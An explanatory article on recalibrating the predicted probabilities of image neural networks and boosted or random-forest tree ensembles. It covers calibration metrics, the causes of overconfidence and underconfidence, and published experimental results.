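# Recalibrating the Confidence of Neural Networks and Tree Ensembles on Image Benchmarks, and What It Costs in Accuracy and Log-Loss

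## What does it mean to recalibrate a classifier, and how is success measured?

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible class. It is calibrated when those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about nine in ten of the photographs it labels "cat" with probability 0.9 should show a cat. Many accurate models are poorly calibrated. Post-hoc recalibration adjusts the probabilities after training without changing the model. It passes the model's outputs through a small correction function, which the user fits on labelled examples kept out of the training data.

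The idea predates machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) in the 40–49% group, so the forecaster slightly underestimated the chance of rain in that range.

Calibration matters most when someone acts on the predicted probability. Suppose a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed detection. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the policy with the least expected harm is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This holds only if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. But a correction that achieves this might change which class the model ranks first and so reduce accuracy, or it might erase distinctions between inputs that the original model had kept apart. The central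 question about these methods is whether lowering calibration error has to cause such damage.

### Where the probabilities come from

A neural network built for classification ends in a layer that computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

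$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 but doesn't change the predicted class. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while confidence also depends on the gaps between the logits, so a network can be accurate and still have badly wrong confidence.

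A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input's features, such as whether a pixel is darker than some threshold, until the input reaches a leaf. It then uses each class's share of the training examples in that leaf as the probability of that class.

A random forest grows many deep trees, each on a random resample of the training data and usually with only a random subset of features available at each split, so that the trees make different mistakes. In the original design, each tree voted for one class. The Python library scikit-learn instead averages the trees' probabilities, according to its manual page *Ensembles*.

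Boosting builds shallow trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones (strictly, to the negative gradient of the loss). The sum is a score that still has to be converted into a probability. With several classes, the method grows one tree per class in every round and applies a softmax to the class totals, so boosted trees have something very like logits, unlike a forest that averages leaf proportions.

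### Calibrating the top class or the whole vector

With more than two classes, "calibrated" has several meanings. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that made the subject popular in deep learning, look only at the predicted class. Write $\hat{Y}$ for that class, $\hat{P}$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the true class. Top-class calibration requires

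$$\mathbb{P}(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Full calibration makes the same demand of the entire probability vector. If $f(X)$ is the model's output for input $X$, then

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid f(X) = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } q.$$

Top-class calibration does not imply that all the class probabilities are calibrated. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives a counterexample. A model issues the forecast (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for every input, while the three classes occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Its confidence is 0.4 and it is right 40% of the time, so top-class calibration holds, but the other two probabilities are each off by 0.2. Always predicting the second class would raise accuracy from 40% to 50%. A model can therefore pass the usual check even when recalibration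 would substantially improve both its accuracy and its probabilities.

The probabilities of the classes below the top one can matter in practice. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two classifiers that both assign a probability of 0.9 to "no creature" in the same road scene. One assigns the remaining 0.1 to a person and the other to an animal. A check on only the top class treats these outputs as identical, though a self-driving car might reasonably respond to them differently.

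Classwise calibration is a compromise that requires each class's predicted probability, taken separately, to match how often that class occurs. A classifier can satisfy both this and top-class calibration without meeting the full condition. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct an example with six equally likely outputs. When the classifier outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), for instance, the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3), but errors in the opposite direction on other outputs cancel the difference.

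Gupta and Ramdas (2021) make a related complaint in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. Top-class calibration pools all predictions with the same confidence, whatever class they name. Suppose a model tells half its patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. If the first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right, the pooled accuracy is 60% and the model counts as calibrated, even though 0.6 is wrong for both groups. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this problem in a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average accuracy matched average confidence almost exactly, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network named one particular class and about 0.9 when it named another. Those two figures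 are rough because nearly 92% of the test images had confidence above 0.9, which left few in this range.

Researchers mostly measure calibration for the top class only. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes this as by far the most used notion of calibration for multiclass problems. Researchers rely on it because checking full calibration takes many examples with nearly the same probability vector, which Gupta and Ramdas consider infeasible with even four or five classes. A low calibration error in a published table therefore usually describes only the top class.

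### Fitting the correction on held-out data

Post-hoc recalibration needs three separate sets of labelled data. The user trains the model $f$ on the training set, runs it on the calibration set, and fits a function $g$ to the outputs and true labels, often by minimising log-loss. This function maps one probability vector to another, so the corrected classifier is $g(f(x))$. The user then compares $f$ with the corrected classifier on a test set that neither fit used.

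The calibration set has to be separate from the training data because models do better on examples they have already seen. A correction fitted to the training data would therefore push probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than they should go, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains. When data are scarce, the library offers cross-validation instead. It splits the data several ways, trains a model on one part of each split, fits a correction on the other part, and averages the predictions of the resulting pairs.

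Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test sets come from the same distribution, so the fitted correction may not work on images of a different kind. The calibration set is also usually much smaller than the training set. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude that the correction must be fairly simple, or it will overfit, in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments.

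Four image collections recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Remaining labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | grey handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 32×32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | colour photographs, 32×32 pixels | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet 2012 | colour photographs of natural scenes | 1,000 | about 1.3 million | 50,000 |

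None of the four datasets comes with an official calibration set, so researchers hold out their own, sometimes from the training data and sometimes from the test data. For the CIFAR datasets, Guo and colleagues took 5,000 images from the training data, leaving 45,000 for training and the full 10,000 for testing. Vasilev and D’yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, kept all 50,000 for training and split the 10,000 test images equally between calibration and testing. On ImageNet, both teams used 25,000 images for calibration and 25,000 for testing. The CIFAR-10 test set contains exactly 1,000 images of each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), which will be useful below.

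### Accuracy, log-loss and Brier score

Take $n$ test examples. Let $y_i$ be the true class of example $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted class, and $p_{ik}$ the probability the model gives to class $k$. The notation $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

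Log-loss, also known as cross entropy or negative log-likelihood, averages minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

The Brier score averages the squared distance between the probability vector and the true label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\right)^2$$

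Lower is better for both the Brier score and log-loss, but log-loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The Brier score of a single example cannot exceed 2, whereas log-loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the true class is given a probability of 0.01 and infinite when that probability is 0, which makes the average over the entire test set infinite too. Log-loss depends only on the probability given to the true class, while the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For an example of class 1, the outputs (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same log-loss, 0.22, but Brier scores of 0.08 and 0.06.

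Log-loss and the Brier score are both proper scores, so their expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. Suppose the first of two classes occurs 80% of the time. The expected log-loss is 0.50 for a forecast of (0.8, 0.2), 0.54 for (0.9, 0.1), and 0.64 for (0.95, 0.05). All three forecasts predict the same class and have the same accuracy, so the extra loss comes entirely from overconfidence. Log-loss is therefore sensitive to calibration, but like any proper score it also includes refinement error, which would remain even after perfect recalibration. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated and simply better at telling the classes apart.

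### The reliability diagram and ECE

To measure calibration by itself, researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins, usually of equal width, and sort the test predictions into them by confidence. For each bin $B_m$, they compute the share of correct predictions, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The basic diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

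Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each gap with the size of its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Consider 1,000 test predictions that fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
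| 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.1 × 0.00 = 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.06, or 6%. The model's mean confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.79, a difference that is also 0.06 because no bin is underconfident. If the middle bin's accuracy were 0.85 instead of 0.65, overall accuracy would rise to 0.85 and match mean confidence, but the ECE would still be 0.06, because the absolute value stops overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another. Opposite errors within a bin do cancel, which is how the two groups of patients above could average out to a perfect score. The ECE estimate is also biased and noisy, and it depends on the choice of bins.

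### Accurate but miscalibrated, calibrated but useless

High accuracy does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy, giving it an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) shows two models with accuracies of 83.8% and 83.4% on the same two-class task. The slightly less accurate one, trained with a different loss function, is clearly better calibrated.

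Berta and colleagues point out that any classifier can be roughly calibrated by replacing its predictions with the class frequencies in the calibration set. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, every image then gets a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes. Confidence is 0.1, accuracy is 10%, and the ECE is zero. The log-loss is 2.30 and the Brier score is 0.90, which anyone could achieve without seeing the images. ECE alone would rank this method above every real correction, so a claim of successful recalibration also needs to report accuracy and a proper score, both before and after the correction.

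## Why do deep networks report the wrong confidence?

Most image networks learn by minimising log-loss on their training images. Log-loss reaches zero only when the true class gets a probability of exactly 1, which the softmax cannot produce from finite logits. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can therefore still lower its training loss by scaling up all its logits, which raises every confidence without changing the predicted classes.

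### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Suppose a network gives every image a logit of 2 for its first choice, 1 for its second and 0 for its third. Its first choice is correct for all its training images and 80% of new ones, and whenever the first choice is wrong, the second is correct. Now suppose training doubles the logits, and then triples them.

| Logits | Confidence | Log-loss, training images | Log-loss, new images | ECE, new images |
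|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The network starts out underconfident on new images, so doubling the logits helps there too. Tripling them still lowers the training loss but makes the network overconfident on new images, where its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is still 80%. This overconfidence doesn't show up on the training images, because accuracy there is 100% and a confidence of 0.95 is, if anything, too low. Between the first row and the last, the loss on a misclassified image rises from 1.41 to 3.05, while the loss on a correctly classified one falls only from 0.41 to 0.05.

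A network's last layer computes the logits as weighted sums, so larger weights mean larger logits. An image's margin is the logit of its true class minus the largest other logit. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) summarises theory showing that, when certain networks can separate the training data perfectly, their weights and margins can keep growing after the last training error is gone. The paper adds that growing margins do not by themselves imply poorer calibration. They make an overconfident bin worse only if its accuracy rises less than its confidence.

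*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) bounds ECE on test images by ECE on training images plus the difference between the two. This bound holds for any two numbers, but it separates how well the network's confidence fits the images it trained on from how much of that fit carries over to new ones. In the last row of the table, training ECE is only 0.05 and the difference is 0.10.

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with each of five optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights), and tracked its expected calibration error (ECE) on training and test images. Training ECE began low, rose, and fell again as the network fitted the training images. Test ECE did not reliably follow, and in some runs it rose while training ECE fell. The most extreme case was Muon, which produced unusually large margins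 on the training images. Training ECE fell to nearly zero, but the network was severely overconfident on test images.

Their explanation rests on a bound. With $K$ classes, and $m$ standing for the smallest margin found within a small distance of an image,

$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-m}\right].$$

An image with $m = 10$ adds almost nothing to the average, while a misclassified image with $m = -3$ adds about 20. Training raises the margins of training images until the right-hand side is tiny, which forces training ECE down, but nothing raises the margins of misclassified test images. A large bound allows miscalibration but doesn't prove it, so the inequality explains why training and test ECE can differ, but not by how much.

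The same difference in calibration between training and new data appears outside classification. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examines seven models that rebuild scenes from photographs and give a confidence for each pixel. The researchers trained a confidence component to the optimum of its loss and found that it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out ones.

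### The 2017 finding

On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer ResNet was far worse calibrated than the older, five-layer LeNet. This surprised Guo and colleagues, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. A Wide ResNet they also tested on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. This 15-point gap is as large as the network's entire ECE, so hardly any of its calibration error can have come from underconfident bins.

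They then varied four features of the networks.

- **Depth.** In ResNets with 64 filters per layer, adding layers raised ECE substantially, even where it reduced classification error.
- **Width.** Adding filters to a 14-layer ResNet had the same effect.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training and makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, at both high and low learning rates.
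- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. In a 110-layer ResNet, strengthening it kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

The last result fits the logit-growth explanation most directly, since weight decay limits the size of the weights. It also means that tuning weight decay for accuracy alone gives too little of it for good calibration. Guo and colleagues note that the leading ImageNet models of 2015 used at most about a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years.

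Guo and colleagues observed this process while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and test error and test log-loss both dropped immediately. Log-loss then climbed for the rest of the run, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class. Stopping at the lowest log-loss would have left accuracy about two percentage points lower.

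Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", and they leave the reasons for these trends to future work. Their caution is warranted because depth, width and batch normalization each change many things about a network at once, so one cannot tell from a rise in ECE which of those changes caused it.

### The misclassified images

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, reducing the learning rate after epochs 150 and 250. Average test log-loss and test ECE both rose markedly after epoch 150. Log-loss was still falling on the correctly classified test images, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. Such a network misclassifies about 5% of the 10,000 test images, so roughly 500 images outweighed the improvement on all the others.

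As training went on, the predicted probabilities also became more concentrated on one class, for both right and wrong predictions. The network's confidence in its wrong predictions therefore rose steadily, as it does in the simple network above when the logits triple.

Mukhoti and colleagues then changed the loss. If $p$ is the probability given to the true class, log-loss is $-\log p$, and focal loss is

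$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where the user chooses $\gamma$. The extra factor shrinks the contribution of images that the network already classifies confidently. For the last layer's weights, it multiplies the log-loss gradient by

$$(1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

With $\gamma = 3$ and $p = 0.9$ this comes to about 0.004, so an image that already has a probability of 0.9 almost stops pushing the weights. The measured weights behaved accordingly. Early in training, the last layer's weights were larger under focal loss than under log-loss. Between epochs 150 and 250, the period in which miscalibration set in, the order reversed. Calibration improved a great deal and accuracy changed little, as these results for ResNet-50 with $\gamma = 3$ show. (Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.)

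| Dataset | ECE, log-loss | ECE, focal loss | Test error, log-loss | Test error, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5% | 5.1% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.3% | 1.9% | 49.8% | 49.7% |

This is better evidence about causes than the 2017 comparisons, because the network stays the same and only the loss differs. It still does not isolate the effect of weight growth, since focal loss also favours more spread-out probabilities in general. Focal loss can also overcorrect. On a two-class film-review sentiment task, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ raised ECE from 7.4% to 16.1% and left the model so underconfident that its logits had to be doubled to calibrate it.

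### Overconfidence in a small and correct model

Overconfidence can arise even in models much simpler than the large networks that can fit their training data perfectly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of an input's features and turns it into a probability with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The proof assumes that the data really do follow a logistic model and that the number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of features $d$. Even under these favorable conditions, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$. Doubling the data about halves the error, but the model remains overconfident.

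Their proof shows where the error comes from. Let $w_\star$ be the true weights, $\hat{w}$ the fitted weights and $\theta$ the angle between them. When the model reports a probability $p$ above 0.5, the true probability is on average

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\|w_\star\|\,Z\right)\right],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The fitted weights reflect noise in the sample as well as the true pattern, and this has two effects. First, the factor in front of $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is below 1, so the model's score is too extreme. If the factor were 0.9, a reported 90% would correspond to about 88%. Second, the fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction and so miss part of what determines the outcome, which the term with $Z$ represents. Because $\sigma$ flattens out at high scores, averaging over that missing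 part lowers the true probability further.

In simulations with 100 features and 400 to 10,000 examples, the fitted models were overconfident every time, by amounts very close to the theory's predictions. Bai and colleagues also fitted a multiclass version to the raw pixels of 25,000 training images from five CIFAR-10 classes. It was overconfident on the real labels and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, which ensured that the fitted model had the correct form.

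The theorem assumes normally distributed features and no penalty on large weights. Adding such a penalty will usually reduce the error. The theorem also lets the number of features $d$ grow with the sample size $n$. If $d$ stays fixed as $n$ increases, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely under classical theory. Replacing $\sigma$ with a specially designed curve produced slight underconfidence, but only for reported probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. The proof does not cover deep networks, but it shows that fitting weights to a finite sample can cause overconfidence even when the model does not memorise the training set, so using a smaller network will not necessarily fix the problem.

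### Newer architectures break the pattern

By 2021 the link between accuracy and overconfidence had weakened. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, evaluated 180 image models from 16 families. On ImageNet, they found three families that were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, before any recalibration:

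- Vision Transformers (ViT), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence
- MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but with simpler layers
- BiT, a family of ResNets trained first on a very large image collection

For comparison, the two ImageNet networks that Guo and colleagues tested had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%.

Within a family, larger or longer-trained models still tended to be more accurate but slightly less well calibrated. A larger ViT had a classification error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, against 19.4% and 1.0% for a smaller one. Longer initial training of one BiT model cut its error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Both results would be expected if confidence still tends to grow faster than accuracy, with the gap widening much more slowly than before. The ResNeXt-WSL family was an exception, as both error and ECE fell with model size.

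The amount of data used for initial training made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models trained first on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, the ECEs of the smallest version were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Neither model size nor training data explained the differences between families, so they concluded that architecture was a major factor. They speculated that ViT and MLP-Mixer benefit from not using convolutions, the small filters that older image networks slide across the picture.

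That conclusion comes from ruling out other explanations, and BiT complicates it. BiT is a convolutional ResNet, yet its confidence was good before any correction. After temperature scaling, its results were similar to those of the 2017 ResNets. So for this design, most of the apparent progress was in the overall level of confidence, which depends on a network's training as well as its architecture.

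Minderer and colleagues also asked how much such differences matter in use. They compared two BiT models in a hypothetical system that can decline to answer when confidence is low, for a fixed penalty. One model's classification error was 8 points lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. It incurred a lower total penalty unless the system declined more than 70% of the images.

### Underconfident networks

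Current training methods can also make networks underconfident. Label smoothing sets the training target for the true class slightly below 1 and splits the remainder evenly among the other classes. With 1,000 classes and a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by about 9.1. A larger gap increases the loss, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. But a network that meets this target reports 90% confidence even for kinds of images it always classifies correctly.

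One family in the 2021 comparison, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident, and it was also the only one trained with label smoothing. To test the connection, Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing and found that smoothing lowered their confidence. ResNets behaved similarly. ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary log-loss had an ECE of 15.3%, and one trained with label smoothing had 15.2%. The first was overconfident, and its logits had to be divided by 1.4 to calibrate it, while the second was underconfident and its logits had to be divided by 0.7.

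*LiST* (2026) sets an explicit limit on how quickly a network's outputs can change as its input changes, which also limits how far apart the logits can be. A tight limit forces the probabilities towards uniform and makes the network underconfident, while a loose one has no effect and leaves the network with its usual overconfidence. On the datasets tested, ECE had a single minimum between these extremes.

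According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on concentrated predictions are now standard in most deep learning software. This makes the underconfidence that Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* less surprising. They compared three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, and the newer three were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while ViT had 81.8% and 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%, so most of its calibration error was a general underconfidence that a single number could correct.

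The result is evidence against any simple explanation based on architecture, because ConvNeXt uses convolutions and BEiT is a transformer, yet both err in the same direction. Hekler and colleagues list design, initial training data, image augmentation and regularization as possible causes, and say that separating them would take large new training experiments. Their ImageNet comparison covers only one trained model of each design, and these models differ in several of those respects at once. Label smoothing is also a plausible cause given the 2021 experiments, but Hekler and colleagues did not test it.

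Underconfidence can also make a model's ECE fall as images get harder. Hekler and colleagues applied blur, noise and other corruptions to the ImageNet test images. The corruptions lowered accuracy more than confidence, so the older models became more overconfident. The newer ones started out underconfident, and their ECE fell as the corruption got worse. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and warned against reading it as better calibration, since such a model's confidence is set for harder images than the ones it usually receives. Recalibrating on clean images removes the underconfidence that had offset the drop in accuracy. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling left EVA with an ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than no correction.

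The ImageNet ranking did not hold on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT to four medical collections, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans. On all four, ResNet and ConvNeXt, the convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, although ConvNeXt had been worse calibrated than ViT on ImageNet.

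Other recent results include errors in both directions. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) starts from an ImageNet network with 79% accuracy and an ECE of 40%. Overconfidence can account for at most 21 points of that ECE, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so at least 19 points must come from underconfidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports underconfidence in CLIP and SigLIP, models that classify an image by comparing it with written labels. It uses their raw cosine similarities as logits. These lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes, no class can get a probability above 0.8%. Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, presumably because they kept the scaling factor CLIP learns in training.

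*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of general-purpose models that answer questions about images, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, on three sets of medical questions. Every model was overconfident in every condition, and larger versions were no better. These models write answers in text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so their results are only loosely comparable with those of ImageNet classifiers.

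## Why do boosted trees and random forests report the wrong confidence?

Tree ensembles can be overconfident or underconfident. AdaBoost, the first widely used boosting method, is underconfident if one reads its share of votes as a probability. Newer boosting methods, like most neural networks, can become overconfident because they minimise log-loss. Random forests can err in either direction, depending on how much their trees disagree. Nearly all the evidence below comes from two-class problems with tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements rather than an image.

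### AdaBoost squeezes its votes towards the middle

AdaBoost starts by giving every training example the same weight. In each round it trains a tree on the weighted examples, gives that tree a voting weight $\alpha_i$ based on its error, and raises the weights of the examples the tree got wrong. Label the two classes −1 and 1, and let $h_i(x)$ be the class that tree $i$ chooses. After $T$ rounds the score is

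$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i h_i(x),$$

and its sign gives the predicted class.

To turn this score into a probability, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, start from a result that Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani published in 2000. AdaBoost in effect minimises the average of $e^{-yF(x)}$, where $y$ is the true label. If inputs like $x$ belong to class 1 with probability $p$, the expected loss is $p\,e^{-F} + (1-p)\,e^{F}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

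$$F(x) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The score $F$ therefore estimates half the log-odds, so the estimated probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-2F})$. A score of 1.1, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.9. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana call this conversion logistic correction.

A more obvious way to get a number between 0 and 1 is the normalised vote, which is the weighted share of trees that choose class 1:

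$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}[h_i(x)=1]}{\sum_i \alpha_i}.$$

If $A$ is the sum of all the voting weights, then $f = \frac{1}{2} + F/(2A)$. Suppose $A = 10$. An input with a true probability of 0.9 should have a score of 1.1, so its vote share is only 0.55. Even a true probability of 0.98 gives a vote share of just 0.60. Further rounds increase $A$, so if the score stays the same, the vote share moves still closer to 0.5. Solving for $p$ gives

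$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2A(2f-1)}},$$

which is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. A reliability diagram of the normalised vote should have this shape too.

Schapire and colleagues had explained the same squeeze in 1998 in terms of margins. An example's margin is the share of votes for its true class minus the share against. They observed that AdaBoost lowers the margins of easy examples to raise those of examples near the class boundary. This happens because an example's training weight is proportional to $e^{-yF}$, so an easy example with $yF = 3$ has a weight of 0.05, while a misclassified one with $yF = -1$ has a weight of 2.7, about 55 times as much. If misclassifying the easy example helps the next tree with the hard one, the mistake adds almost nothing to the tree's weighted error. Over many rounds, these mistakes pull the vote shares of easy examples away from 0 and 1.

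Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that on forest cover data, as boosting went from 1 round to 1,024, the normalised votes moved away from 0 and 1 and clustered on either side of 0.5. They then boosted trees for 1,024 rounds on eight problems. No votes came close to 0 or 1 except on one problem, where only 3% of examples were positive and some votes approached 0. All eight reliability diagrams were sigmoid-shaped.

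### Boosting on log-loss can overshoot

The most popular boosting libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, normally minimise log-loss when they classify. Their score estimates the full log-odds, so the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it directly into a probability, without compressing it as the normalised vote does. But a sum of large trees can separate the training examples perfectly. After that, training can keep lowering the log-loss by making the scores more extreme, just as a neural network can by enlarging its logits.

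Suppose ten training examples always fall into the same leaf and all belong to class 1, although 10% of new inputs in that region will belong to the other class. Boosting starts from a probability of 0.5. In a common version of the method, each round adds

$$0.1 \times \frac{\sum (y-p)}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

to the log-odds of these examples, where $y$ is now 1 or 0 and 0.1 is the learning rate. Since every label is 1, this simplifies to $0.1/p$. The predicted probability reaches 0.82 after 10 rounds and 0.997 after 50, while the true frequency is 0.9. The model is underconfident at first and overconfident later, and none of the ten training labels gives it a reason to stop in between. Penalties on large leaf values, which XGBoost includes, slow this growth.

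### Recalibrating boosted trees on eight tabular problems

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested both kinds of boosting on the same eight two-class problems. All use tabular data, covering subjects such as census records, particle physics and medicine. Two are letter-recognition tasks, but the model receives summary measurements of each letter instead of pixels. They first presented this work in 2005, before any of today's popular boosting libraries existed.

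They boosted full decision trees and stumps, which are trees with a single split. They tried several styles of tree and many different numbers of rounds, and reported the best model for each combination. They then compared the raw votes with the results of logistic correction, Platt scaling (which fits a sigmoid curve to held-out predictions) and isotonic regression (which fits a non-decreasing step function). They also trained models that minimised log-loss from the start. The table gives the mean cross entropy over the eight problems.

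| Method | Boosted stumps | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, raw votes | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| AdaBoost with Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| AdaBoost with isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |
| AdaBoost with logistic correction | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on log-loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

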